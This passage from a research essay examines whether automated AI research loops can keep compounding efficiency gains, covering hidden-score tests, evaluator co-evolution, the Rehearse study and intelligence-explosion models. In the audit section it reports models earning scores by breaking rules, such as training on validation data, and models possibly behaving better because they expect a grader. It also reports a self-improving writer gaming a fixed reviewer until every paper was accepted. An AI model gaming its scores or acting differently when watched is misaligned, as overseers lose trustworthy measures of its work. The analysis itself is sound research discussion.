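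If the goal changes as knowledge grows, past lessons stop being useful. A laboratory might spend a year making models cheaper to train, then find that the cost of running them matters more. Its measurements are still correct, but its judgment of which changes are good no longer fits the goal.

### Hiding the score

For four of TasteVal's eight tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also wrote a version that withholds the validation data, the scoring function, and the score usually given after each experiment. The instructions mention a hidden score but not how the test computes it. Two models tried each of these tasks six times.

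| Model | Multiplier with the score | Multiplier without it | Share retained (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 | 49% (19–104%) |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 | 40% (13–110%) |

Both intervals include 100%, so neither drop is statistically significant. The human experts were not tested on the harder version, so the second column compares models without a score to experts who had one. The experts would probably have been slower without a score too, so Jaffe and Sherburn treat these multipliers as lower bounds on how the models compare with experts under equal conditions.

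In almost every run, the models built their own test sets. Opus 5.0 often assembled them from public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and its scores on that part often predicted the real score poorly. A capable researcher can thus partly make up for a missing score, but only with a proxy that may be wrong.

If hiding the score does halve the multiplier, models would make up the loss with one more doubling, which has recently taken about three months. This assumes that multipliers grow as fast without a score as with one. The two models lost similar proportions, so there is no sign that growth differs, but a test of two models on four tasks would be unlikely to detect a difference.

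The test also leaves open the harder case, common in research, where no score exists. Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models no feedback during an attempt, but they took care to keep the instructions clear enough for the models to form a reasonable idea of the goal, and a real score still determined the final result.

A model's own opinion is a poor substitute. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), cites evidence that language models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make their answers worse. The survey also describes experiments that rewarded models for giving consistent answers about images. Their answers became more consistent, but the models paid too little attention to the images and relied on language patterns. Chen and colleagues call this a self-confirming loop.

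### Raising the score without reaching the goal

Jaffe and Sherburn had a model based on Opus 5.5 audit the full record of every TasteVal run for submissions that had earned their scores by breaking the rules. They confirmed each flagged submission by hand and discarded it. The auditor flagged none of the official submissions from Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.0 at its highest reasoning setting. Among the other models, Kimi K2.5 had the highest share of runs with a rule-breaking official submission, at 10%. The most common violation, found in a third of the invalid submissions, was training on the validation data, which is used to compute the visible score.

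The low rates are encouraging, but Jaffe and Sherburn attribute them partly to careful design of the tasks and instructions. They checked by hand only what the auditor had flagged, so the figures exclude any violation it missed. The models may also have behaved well because they expected to be checked. In about half of 16 runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, Fable 5.1 discussed a possible grader, and it often followed the stricter reading of the rules in doubtful cases. In one run, it reasoned that disqualification would outweigh the modest gain on offer.

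The audit is weak evidence of what a research loop would do, because nobody trained these models on their test scores. In a loop, a trick that happens to raise the score becomes more likely in the next round. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports the result of such pressure on a paper-writing program that improved itself against a fixed automated reviewer. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers used to measure progress, far above the acceptance rate for papers by people. Whatever the quality of the papers, the score could not guide further improvement once it stayed at its maximum.

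### Schaul's three conditions

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, asks what a learning system would need in order to keep improving with no new information from outside. An observer outside the system judges the agent's performance but can't send that judgement back in. The agent therefore has to learn from a proxy inside the system, such as a reward function or an automated critic. Schaul argues that it can master any desired capability if three conditions hold:

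- The feedback is informative enough, and it matches what the observer wants throughout training.
- The agent's experience covers the situations the observer cares about.
- The agent has sufficient capacity and resources, such as memory and computing power.

He expects growing computing power to ease the limits on capacity, but treats feedback and coverage as limits in principle. Learning can correct behaviour that earns poor feedback, but not a mistake in the feedback itself, because nothing inside the system compares that proxy with the observer's wishes. Such a mistake persists however long training lasts.

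Go meets the condition on feedback almost perfectly, because the observer wants the program to win and the program learns from wins. KataGo's weakness against rings of stones shows that coverage is a separate condition. Its score was correct, but self-play probably gave it too little experience of the positions where it failed. The same problem can occur in research. When Si and colleagues trained a model on the results of its ideas, it settled on two easy changes and stopped exploring most alternatives.

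Schaul illustrates his argument with an imaginary system that writes mathematics. It earns one point for each new proof of a statement in a collection of theorems and conjectures, and it can add useful intermediate results to a second collection. The observer wants only a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem. A checker ensures that every point reflects a valid proof, but the points don't measure progress on the hypothesis, since the system might earn thousands from easier theorems. Schaul hopes that a growing stock of proven results eventually brings the hard problem within reach. He acknowledges that an exact checker avoids most of the difficulty with feedback.

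A research laboratory isn't closed in this way, because its experiments produce new facts. In LM2LM, real runs corrected the predictor when it overestimated the effect of changing the optimiser. But experiments only provide the measurements somebody chose to make. They can show that a prediction about test error was wrong, but they can't show that test error was the wrong thing to care about. An automated laboratory is therefore still closed with respect to its objective unless somebody outside it keeps supplying judgements about that objective.

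Schaul's own answer is to have the agent practise many narrow tasks, which he calls language games, each with a reliable score. A higher-level critic decides which tasks are worth practising. It can monitor the agent's practice on a task for a while and drop the task if it does more harm than good, so it doesn't have to judge every answer.

However, choosing among tasks is close to how a researcher chooses a problem. Schaul concedes that an agent that both invents and selects its own tasks no longer has well-defined feedback for those choices. He leaves open whether a proxy such as the agent's rate of learning would be enough. His paper is a position paper with no experiments, so it explains what a loop needs but doesn't show that anyone can build one.

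### Measures that stay the same

A strong reply to the objection is that parts of AI research already have a stable measure, such as the loss a model reaches for a given amount of training compute. For a language model, the loss is usually the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each token of text it hasn't seen. If the loss falls from 3.0 to 2.9 (using natural logarithms), the model gives the correct token about 10% more probability on average. A drop of this size means the same thing every year if the text and its division into tokens stay the same, so researchers can accumulate improvements much as a Go program does.

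Prediction loss is a stable measure, but it isn't the goal. Schaul describes it as well grounded but insufficiently aligned with how people use the models. An exact measure may also contain a debatable choice. In the multilingual example task that Jaffe and Sherburn published, the score is an average loss in which all nine languages count equally, so Zulu makes up 11% of it. If the languages were weighted by the amount of available text, Zulu's share would be about 0.2%. A researcher might repeat the Zulu text several times under equal weighting and ignore it under proportional weighting.

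A laboratory that changed from one rule to the other would have to re-evaluate its earlier experiments but not rerun them. If it had recorded the nine losses separately, it could calculate the new averages immediately. Changing goals takes much less work when the records contain detailed measurements and not just verdicts, but only if those measurements cover what the laboratory later cares about.

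Even a reliable score doesn't guarantee steady progress, because the training process can be unstable. Chen and colleagues describe a model that learned to write code from a reward based on whether the code was correct. Its success rate rose and then collapsed within the same training run, sometimes almost to zero.

### Evaluators that improve with the researcher

Another reply is that the evaluator can improve along with the system it judges. *The Red Queen hypothesis*, a July 2026 University of Cambridge account of work by Iacob and colleagues, quotes Iacob as saying that a fixed test becomes a ceiling for a self-improving agent. The title comes from a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do too.

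The system keeps an archive of programs. Each contains an agent that does the task, an evaluator that judges such work, and a further agent that edits the code of both. The search changes prompts, tools and code, not the weights of the underlying language models, so it involves no distillation. It proceeds in periods called epochs:

1. Keep one evaluator fixed and use it to judge every agent.
2. In the meantime, develop rival evaluators and test them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with trusted answers, such as proofs that people have graded.
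3. At the end of the epoch, replace the current evaluator only if a rival does better on the anchor.
4. After a replacement, erase the scores that depended on the old evaluator, but keep the agents and their work. Judge old work again only when the search returns to it.

To avoid promoting an evaluator that was merely lucky, the system ranks each candidate by the accuracy it has a 95% chance of exceeding under the system's statistical model. An evaluator that is right on five examples out of five gets 0.61, and one that is right on 90 out of 100 gets 0.84.

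Erasing old scores is a practical way to handle a changing standard. When the team left them in place, the verdicts of retired reviewers kept influencing the search, and replacements eventually stopped. Judging old work again uses compute, but because each epoch ends after about twice as many evaluations as the one before, the extra judgements number at most twice the evaluations in the whole search.

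The table compares the system with a similar search that keeps its evaluator fixed.

| Task | Fixed evaluator | Changing evaluator | Final judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks (DeepSWE) | 75.0% solved | 82.1% solved | The benchmark's tests |
| Programming exercises (Polyglot) | 69.9% solved | 71.7% solved | The benchmark's tests |
| Writing papers | 21.8% accepted | 38.8% accepted | Four automated reviewers |
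| Writing Olympiad proofs | 3.73 points out of 7 | 4.33 points out of 7 | Three automated graders |

The coding results have the most reliable judges but the smallest differences: 23 solved tasks against 21 on DeepSWE's 28-task final test, and 119 against 116 on Polyglot. In both cases, the benchmark's own tests also guided the search, and the evolving code reviewer only supplemented them.

The gain in paper writing is larger. Acceptance rises from 26% to 42% even without the system's own reviewer, which was one of the four judges. But one judge accepted 2% of the improved writer's papers and another accepted 81%, so the average may be a poor measure of quality.

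With the Olympiad proofs, it is hard to tell improvement from a shared blind spot. The best prover's own grader gave full marks to 12 of its 20 proofs, while the other two graders gave full marks to 8 and 9. For each of the other provers, all three graders gave the same number of full marks. The best prover's grader agreed with human grades better than the other two did, so it may have recognised good proofs that they missed. Or the prover may have learned to satisfy that grader. Human experts could settle the question, but Iacob and colleagues used only automated judges for the new papers and proofs.

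### What ties a changing evaluator to the goal

The anchor prevents the agents and evaluators from drifting together towards a standard of their own, but it also limits how far they can improve. If the system compares evaluators exactly on an anchor of 100 equally weighted examples, each replacement must get at least one more example right than the evaluator before it, so there can be at most 100 replacements. Iacob and colleagues warn that evaluators can drift if the anchor is weak, and that even a good anchor confines them to its own standard. To improve beyond that standard, the system needs an additional objective.

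They added one for paper reviewing. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. In their own system, they therefore collected the AI-written papers that each replaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of both kinds, but it agreed with human decisions 80% of the time, compared with 88% for the more lenient reviewer. Later reviewers were also rewarded for rejecting any collected paper, though no person had read these papers to see whether they deserved rejection. Equal acceptance rates are correct only if the two sets of papers were equally good.

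Iacob and colleagues also changed the task during a search. Agents wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and the researchers gradually added larger obstacles. They then tested whether the agents could write rewards that taught the robot to jump. All five searches with obstacles produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five without them. Lessons can therefore remain useful after the task changes, at least when the new task uses similar skills.

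In all these experiments, people supplied the anchor, the extra objective or the schedule of obstacles. The evaluators became better at measuring something people had already chosen, which helps with scores that are easy to exploit, but they didn't identify anything else worth measuring. According to the University of Cambridge, the researchers describe the work as preliminary and say that longer searches are needed to find out how far it can go.

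### Which kinds of research fit

Chen and colleagues rank the signals that can guide self-improvement by strength, with formal checkers at the top and a model's assessment of itself at the bottom. They observe that reported gains are larger with stronger signals. This is their interpretation of a young literature, in which 74% of the papers date from 2026, but it agrees with the experiments above.

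By this standard, the best candidates for a research loop are projects that aim to reach a given loss with less compute, speed up a routine without changing its output, or prove a statement that somebody has already written down. In these areas, a saving made in one round still counts as a saving in the next. The main danger is overfitting to a particular test, which fresh test data and repeated runs can reduce.

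Work that depends on expert judgement, such as reviewing papers or grading informal proofs, fits this model less well. A loop can learn from a stock of trusted judgements, but people have to add new ones as its output becomes less like the existing examples. The judgements may also be inconsistent. Baig, Joren and Benton's test suggests that experienced researchers often disagree about which proposal is better, so a stock built from such preferences would contain many doubtful labels.

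Choosing the problem is the part of research that expert iteration models worst. Chen and colleagues distinguish between checking a result and deciding what deserves evaluation, and a better checker helps only with the first. It may take years to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing, and nobody sees what the same people and chips would have produced on another one. A loop that learned from such outcomes would have very few of them, and each would reflect what people valued at the time.

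## The objection that research has no stable rules

A research loop could have a fixed goal and a reliable score and still lose the benefit of what it learns. The rules of Go don't change during training, so a lesson about capturing stones stays valid. In research, the options change as laboratories acquire new chips, new software and larger budgets, and as their own discoveries affect which experiments are worth running next. The best way to train one kind of network may reveal little about how to train the network that replaces it. If lessons go out of date fast enough, each round of research has to replace old knowledge before it can add to it.

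### When old results keep their value

The Hex experiments included a small test of whether old data stays useful in a game. Basic expert iteration discards its expert moves after each round. Anthony and colleagues also tried two versions that kept moves from earlier rounds. One produced 24,300 new moves per round and trained on the latest 243,000, so a move dropped out after ten rounds. The other kept every move and enlarged its collection by 10% each round. Both played much better than the basic version, and the one that kept every move was marginally stronger.

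The advantage was small, and the two versions also added new moves at different rates, so it is only weak evidence that the oldest moves helped. But those moves evidently did little harm, even though they came from a weaker search. A weak search often finds the right move, and a move that wins a given Hex position still wins it in later rounds.

An experimental result also stays true, but only of the setup that produced it, meaning a particular model size, body of text, and combination of other methods. It may no longer apply to the setup researchers use now. An old result stays useful as long as the two setups are alike in the respects that matter, and researchers often don't know in advance which respects those are.

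### Unknown rules and changing rules

MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, seems at first to answer the objection, because it learned Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) explain that AlphaZero's search needs the rules to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. MuZero uses a learned model for all three. A network turns the current position into a set of numbers and predicts how they change after each imagined move. These numbers only have to support good predictions of the search's preferred moves and the final result, so they don't have to represent a board. MuZero still receives a list of legal moves for the actual position, but not for the positions it imagines.

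MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. Its learned model was also reliable in much longer searches than the ones used in training, which took about a tenth of a second. In Go, MuZero still matched a program with the exact rules when both had ten seconds per move. On 57 Atari games, extra search helped less, and the gains stopped at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate for those games.

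Expert iteration can therefore work when the rules are unknown and have to be learned. A researcher who can't calculate the result of an experiment may still learn to predict it, as LM2LM's predictor did. But the rules of each game stayed the same throughout MuZero's training, so all its experience of a game was evidence about the same rules. Its success doesn't show that expert iteration can keep up with rules that change.

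MuZero Reanalyze, a variant of MuZero, returns to positions from earlier games, searches them again with the latest network, and uses the new recommendations in 80% of its training updates. With 200 million frames of play per Atari game, its median score was 731%, where 0% is random play and 100% is the level of human testers. The best earlier method with the same amount of play reached 431%.

A researcher could do something similar by rereading old experimental records with a better understanding, which takes no experimental compute. This works when only the interpretation is out of date. If a larger model or a new chip would have changed the result, rereading won't reveal that, and someone has to rerun the experiment.

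### Findings that depend on scale

The compute used to train leading models has grown about fourfold a year, so researchers keep applying their findings at scales where nobody has tested them. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined how much this difference in scale matters. They started with an estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In small models, the improvements they tested cut compute by a combined factor of less than ten.

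They then trained many sizes of transformer, the design behind today's language models, and of LSTM, the older design it replaced. After subtracting the error that no model can avoid, they found that the transformer's error fell in proportion to C^−0.093, where C is training compute, and the LSTM's in proportion to C^−0.067. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, a transformer therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or about C^0.72. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the transformer's compute advantage by 10^0.28, or 1.9. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of error and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

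The other improvement that depended on scale was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into the model. Under their rule, ten times the compute would go to a model 5.4 times larger, trained on 1.9 times as much text. Later work found that they had misjudged the trend, partly because their runs were small. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. The older rule wastes little compute at the scales Kaplan and colleagues tested, but much more at larger scales.

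Gundlach and colleagues combined these results into an estimate for models trained with typical 2023 budgets.

| Improvement | Estimated saving at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold |
| Better division between model size and text | 3.7-fold |
| All changes whose value does not depend on scale | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

If every halving of the compute needed counts equally, the two improvements that depend on scale make up 88% of the total. Part of that 88% also appears in small runs, where the transformer already beats the LSTM. At 10^16 arithmetic operations, about a millionth of the 2023 budget, the total saving may have been only 20-fold, or 4.3 halvings. The full 3,360-fold saving is 11.7 halvings, so on these figures about 63% of the gains appear only above 10^16 operations.

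The estimate relies on a long extrapolation. The largest models had 29 million parameters, and typical 2023 compute budgets were about 100,000 times larger than those of the biggest runs. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, although the same two improvements would still provide most of it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* reaches a different conclusion about scale, since its statistical fits to published results suggest that changes in the exponents contributed very little. The direct comparison by Gundlach and colleagues is better evidence about transformers and LSTMs, because they trained both on the same data, but it doesn't settle the size of the effect in 2023.

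One discovery can also reduce the value of another. At the error level where the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, multiplying the gains from its separate components would have predicted a factor of 21.7. Two changes that fix the same weakness can't both deliver their full benefit. A loop's own discoveries therefore alter its options, since a change that produced a large gain last year may add less today.

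Dependence on scale is a particular problem for automated researchers that learn from small experiments, as those in the LM2LM project did. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an important improvement may look modest, or even do harm, in a small test. Rewarding the researchers for results in small tests would train them to avoid such improvements.

The choice of baseline can also make savings appear to compound when nobody has discovered anything. Suppose a laboratory uses the same design every year, a transformer that activates only part of its network for each token, and steadily increases its training compute. Its efficiency seems to rise by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but it stays twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer throughout.

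### Judgement late in a research loop

Conditions also change within a single project, because each accepted change alters the program that the next one modifies. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) studied loops in which a language model proposes a change to a training program, runs it, and keeps the change if the score improves. In public records of such loops, 70% of the changes helped in the first two rounds, but 43% did from the sixth round on. The average gain from a helpful change fell from 3.6% to 0.3%.

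The test of judgement before a run asked language models to predict which of two changes would do better, using 366 pairs from 39 tasks. In 296 pairs, both changes started from the same version of the program, and one had improved the score while the other hadn't. In the other 70, both had helped, and the correct answer was the one with the larger gain. The models read a description of each change and a reason why it might work, but not its result. Each model compared every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a verdict counted only if both answers agreed.

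| Stage and information | Pairs with a verdict | Verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Few accepted changes, no record of past attempts | 76% | 82.8% |
| Three or more accepted changes, no record | 85% | 56.9% |
| Three or more accepted changes, with similar past attempts | 77% | 83.5% |

Without a record of past attempts, the judge gave slightly more verdicts late in the loop, but they were not much better than guesses. Ji and Ding call this the confidence cliff. Their remedy, Rehearse, shows the judge only earlier attempts at the same task that resemble the proposals, with one line for each stating the change and whether it worked. This returned late accuracy to its early level. Showing the whole history was less effective (70.8%), and adding the recorded reasons for failures to the selected attempts reduced accuracy to 80.6%. The records raised accuracy from 63.4% to 82.5% even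 on late pairs where the judge gave a verdict both with and without them, so the improvement didn't come only from skipping hard cases.

Ji and Ding say their comparison doesn't establish why accuracy falls. They note that later proposals build on more successful changes, which fits the objection that the rules have changed. But they add that late decisions may also differ in how much improvement is still possible, in the kinds of change proposed, and in difficulty. The remedy worked, which shows that past attempts contained information the judge lacked. That information might have been about how the program had changed, or just that somebody had already tried nearly the same idea.

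Whatever the cause, the remedy is some evidence against the strongest version of the objection, because results from earlier versions of a program still helped to predict what would work after several more changes. But these results had to be used with care. In one case the loop rejected a reduction in weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small, from 0.2 to 0.15, but kept three increases in a row, up to 0.35. A simple rule that always chose the proposal less similar to past failures was right in only 11 of the 23 late pairs it decided.

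Ji and Ding also tested Rehearse in working loops, with 4,000 training runs in total. Before each run, the model proposed five changes, and the judge compared all five and picked one. The table shows the average improvement over the starting program after 100 experiments, with five repetitions of each loop.

| Task | Ordinary loop | With Rehearse |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model (reduction in error) | 7.1% | 10.7% |
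| Classifying images (gain in accuracy) | 2.10% | 2.85% |
| Forecasting a time series (reduction in error) | 40.1% | 54.0% |

The parts were also tested separately on the language-model task. Proposing five changes and running the first gave an improvement of 6.9%, no better than the ordinary loop. Letting the judge choose among the five without any record of past attempts raised the improvement to 8.4%, and adding the records produced the rest of the gain. On the other two tasks, Rehearse needed 54 and 63 experiments to match the ordinary loop's results after 100. That is a compute multiplier of about 1.9 and 1.6, not counting the compute for the 20 comparisons before each run.

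The task and the time limit per run stayed fixed in all these loops. The loops tested whether judgement stays reliable as a program changes in small steps, but not whether it stays reliable after a new generation of chips or a thousandfold increase in scale.

### Why a loop might cope with change

Self-play also involves change, because each round brings a stronger opponent. Anthony and colleagues credit the Hex program's steady progress to a search that checks many replies. But the search can do this only because the rules define every possible reply, including those the current opponent would never choose. A research loop can't prepare in the same way for a training method that nobody has invented. Self-play shows that a loop can handle changing behaviour within a fixed set of options, which is easier than handling new options.

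A better reply is that much of what AI research depends on doesn't change. Matrix multiplication follows the same arithmetic in every project, and a given chip's memory and speed are fixed. Many training methods are also stable. Gundlach and colleagues built a transformer with older components and found that its error fell with compute almost as fast as the modern version's (exponents of 0.089 and 0.093). The benefit of a better optimiser also appeared to be about the same at every size they tested. Most of the changes they examined therefore seem to carry over between scales, but most of the estimated savings came from the two that don't. A research loop could learn many lasting lessons and still misjudge the changes that save the most.

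Researchers can also look for dependence on scale directly, by testing an idea at several sizes and extending the trend. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight older graphics processors, using under 600 chip-hours. These small runs showed that the transformer improves faster with compute than the LSTM. However, Gundlach and colleagues already knew, with hindsight, which two designs to compare. A good fit to small runs also doesn't guarantee a correct forecast, as Kaplan and colleagues' rule showed.

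Testing each idea at several sizes takes more compute than testing it at one, and the increase depends on whether the added tests are smaller or larger. If a laboratory already tests every idea at one size, adding two smaller tests, at a tenth and a hundredth of the compute, increases the total by only 11%. Adding two larger tests instead, at ten and a hundred times the compute, makes the total 111 times as large.

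### What relearning does to compounding

Finally, a researcher whose lessons go out of date can learn new ones. LM2LM's predictor stayed useful because the team kept giving it fresh results. But experiments that replace outdated knowledge use compute that could have gone into finding new savings, and this can limit total savings even if the researcher never stops learning.

Suppose a laboratory initially needs 1,000 hours of computing per useful result, and each round of research teaches it enough to halve the hours needed. Between rounds, its tools or the scale of its models change, and only a share r of its accumulated halvings still applies. At the end of round n, the halvings that apply total 1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1). If r is less than 1, this sum never exceeds 1/(1 − r). The table shows the hours needed at the end of each round.

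| Share of savings that survives each change | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500 | 250 | 125 | 1 | none |
| 90% | 500 | 268 | 153 | 11 | 1 |
| 50% | 500 | 354 | 297 | 250 | 250 |

If 90% survives, savings can still reach about a thousandfold, so the limit hardly matters for a long time. If only half survives, savings stop at fourfold. None of the experiments above measures this share. Rehearse suggests it can be high within one project, but the findings on scale suggest it could be much lower when training compute grows by many orders of magnitude.

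The calculation assumes that every round adds the same amount of knowledge. If each round added more than the last, the gains could outpace the losses. But when a loop's own discoveries make its earlier knowledge obsolete, faster progress also means faster losses, so acceleration is harder to sustain than steady improvement.

Self-sustaining acceleration also has to happen without growth in computing power, but the savings from algorithmic progress have been much smaller at a fixed compute budget. At 10^16 operations, the saving was 20-fold over 11 years, or about 1.31-fold a year, compared with an estimated 2.1-fold a year when budgets grew every year. Cunningham and colleagues therefore count the historical dependence of algorithmic progress on growing compute as evidence against such an acceleration.

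The historical rate at a fixed scale may be a poor guide to what a loop could achieve at that scale. Researchers who expected larger budgets had more reason to look for methods that worked well at large scale than for ways to save compute in small runs. A loop with a fixed stock of chips would concentrate on saving compute at the scales it could reach. Its findings would also become outdated less often, because its hardware and its largest possible run would stay the same.

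## When savings on experiments compound and when they run out

Savings on experiments come faster over time only if each gain in the researcher's ability outweighs the increase in difficulty of finding the next improvement. A laboratory can therefore have a feedback loop in which each saving still takes longer to achieve than the last.

### How strong the loop has to be

Cunningham and colleagues state the condition in terms of algorithmic efficiency, A, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Halving the compute needed doubles A. They describe each link in the loop by an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input.

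A higher A affects the pace of discovery by two routes. Directly, existing methods may suggest new ones or leave fewer to find. Indirectly, more efficient training produces more capable AI, which then does better research. The total elasticity, E, combines them:

E = d + b × c

Here d is the direct elasticity of discovery to efficiency, c is the elasticity of AI capability to efficiency, and b is the elasticity of discovery to AI capability. The indirect effect is the product of b and c, so a low value of either reduces the whole effect. If d is 0.3, b is 0.5 and c is 0.8, then E is 0.3 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.7.

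As long as E is constant and outside inputs such as chips and human labour stay fixed, efficiency improves at the rate

dA/dt = k × A^E

where k is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, k × A^(E − 1). It falls as A rises if E is below 1, stays the same if E is exactly 1, and rises if E is above 1.

By the same equation, going from A to 2A takes A^(1 − E) × (2^(1 − E) − 1) / (k(1 − E)), provided E isn't exactly 1. The next doubling starts from 2A, so it takes 2^(1 − E) times as long. The table applies this rule to a first doubling that takes 12 months.

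| Total elasticity | Second doubling | Third doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14.8 months | 18.2 months | 78 months | 30 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 3.4 months | 6 years |

In the example with E at 0.7, the feedback loop contributes 0.4 of that 0.7. Without it, E would be 0.3, and the second and third doublings would take 19.5 and 31.7 months. The loop therefore makes research much faster, but progress still slows down. The laboratory whose halvings took one, two and four years corresponds to an E of zero, because its efficiency rose by the same absolute amount every year.

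According to Cunningham and colleagues, the direct elasticity is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors. Studies of past progress in software and AI algorithms also find that it is too low to produce acceleration without further feedback. Acceleration would have to come from AI's own contribution to research.

When E is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last but is just as large, and the equation sets no limit on how many can occur. At an E of 0.7, for example, the tenth doubling still arrives and an eleventh can follow. This differs from the shrinking gap in Hex, where each round gained less than the one before and the total gain had a limit.

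An E above 1 doesn't guarantee endless savings either. At an E of 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 93 months, which is impossible. Whatever the value of E, any ceiling on savings must come from something else.

### Limits on the efficiency of software

One reason savings might run out is that no program can do a given job with arbitrarily little computation. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden guess that training efficiency could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching this limit. They start from AI that already provides the 900-fold increase in thinking imagined in Forethought's interviews with researchers.

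The first part of the estimate compares this AI with a person. They assume that training it takes 10^28 arithmetic operations, while a human brain performs around 10^24 over a lifetime of learning. Allowing for uncertainty in both figures, they put the gap at two to six orders of magnitude. They then add four to ten orders of magnitude for improvements on human learning, because people see little data for the size of their brains, spend much of their time on irrelevant material, and can't copy what they know directly to one another. Their guesses for such factors added up to as much as 14 orders of magnitude, but they cut this to 10 because some of the gains might overlap.

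They call this distance a massive uncertainty. They add that the largest measured gain in training efficiency they know of was about a hundredfold, over three years. Their range describes how much capability could rise on a fixed amount of compute. It doesn't describe how far the compute needed to reproduce today's capability could fall, and those savings may run out sooner.

Forethought's model also shows how acceleration can end long before the limit. It describes progress by the returns to research, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Davidson and Houlden's median starting value is 1.2. After they allow for the diminishing value of extra researchers, this corresponds to an E of about 1.05, so at first each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last. They assume the returns then fall steadily to zero at the limit. The returns drop below 1 after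 a sixth of the doublings, and progress slows from then on. Halfway to the limit, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last.

Davidson and Houlden reached their starting value of 1.2 by adjusting the returns of 1.4 found in image-recognition data. They doubled that figure because better training also produces more capable researchers, raised it again for improvements made after the main training run, and then reduced it for fixed hardware and falling returns. Without the doubling, the same steps would give about 0.6, and research would slow down from the start. They base the doubling on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, neither of which measures automated research directly.

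A limit may also depend on how much compute is available. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only when there is enough training compute to use them. With a fixed stock of chips, capability then plateaus however good the algorithms become. They don't claim that AI research works this way, but their case is a simple example of the dependence on scale that Gundlach and colleagues found.

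### Experiments that thinking can't replace

Savings also run out if some experiments are necessary no matter how good a researcher's judgement is. Suppose a result takes 1,000 hours of computing, of which 900 are exploration and 100 are a final confirming run. If better judgement shortens only the exploration, the total cannot fall below 100 hours.

Improvements in judgement also save a smaller share of total compute as exploration shrinks. A 1% cut in exploration saves 0.9% of all the compute at first, 0.5% once exploration takes only 100 hours, and 0.09% at 10 hours. A loop's E could therefore start above 1 and fall below it as earlier savings shrink exploration.

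Economists often use a more gradual version of this idea, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution formula. Davidson applies it to AI research in his Forethought note on compute bottlenecks:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is the amount of thinking that goes into research. The weight α sets the relative importance of compute and thinking, and Davidson sets it to 0.5 so that they count equally. He starts Y, K and L at 1. The parameter ρ describes how easily thinking can replace compute. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so if K stays at 1, Y can't exceed 0.5^(1/ρ).

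With ρ at −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make progress only about 30 times as fast as today. With ρ at −0.4, which corresponds to an estimate from American manufacturing, the ceiling is about 6. The table shows how the pace approaches these limits.

| Increase in thinking | Pace if ρ = −0.4 | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
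| 10-fold | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100-fold | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000-fold | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000-fold | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | Unlimited |

Davidson thinks ρ for AI research probably lies between −0.2 and 0, and that where it falls in this range matters little until thinking has increased by several orders of magnitude. But after a thousandfold increase, values of −0.2 and 0 already imply paces that differ by a factor of three.

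Davidson first questions the data behind the pessimistic estimates. Economists typically estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, so applying their figures to a thousandfold increase is a very long extrapolation. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that companies eventually reorganise production around whatever they have in abundance, and Davidson adds that fast-thinking machines might reorganise research within days or weeks.

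Davidson argues that better algorithms make experiments need less computing power. A sceptic might object that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of computing power. If these experiments were the bottleneck, progress should have slowed. His reply is persuasive about the past, but the number of researchers has also grown, which may have made up for having fewer large experiments.

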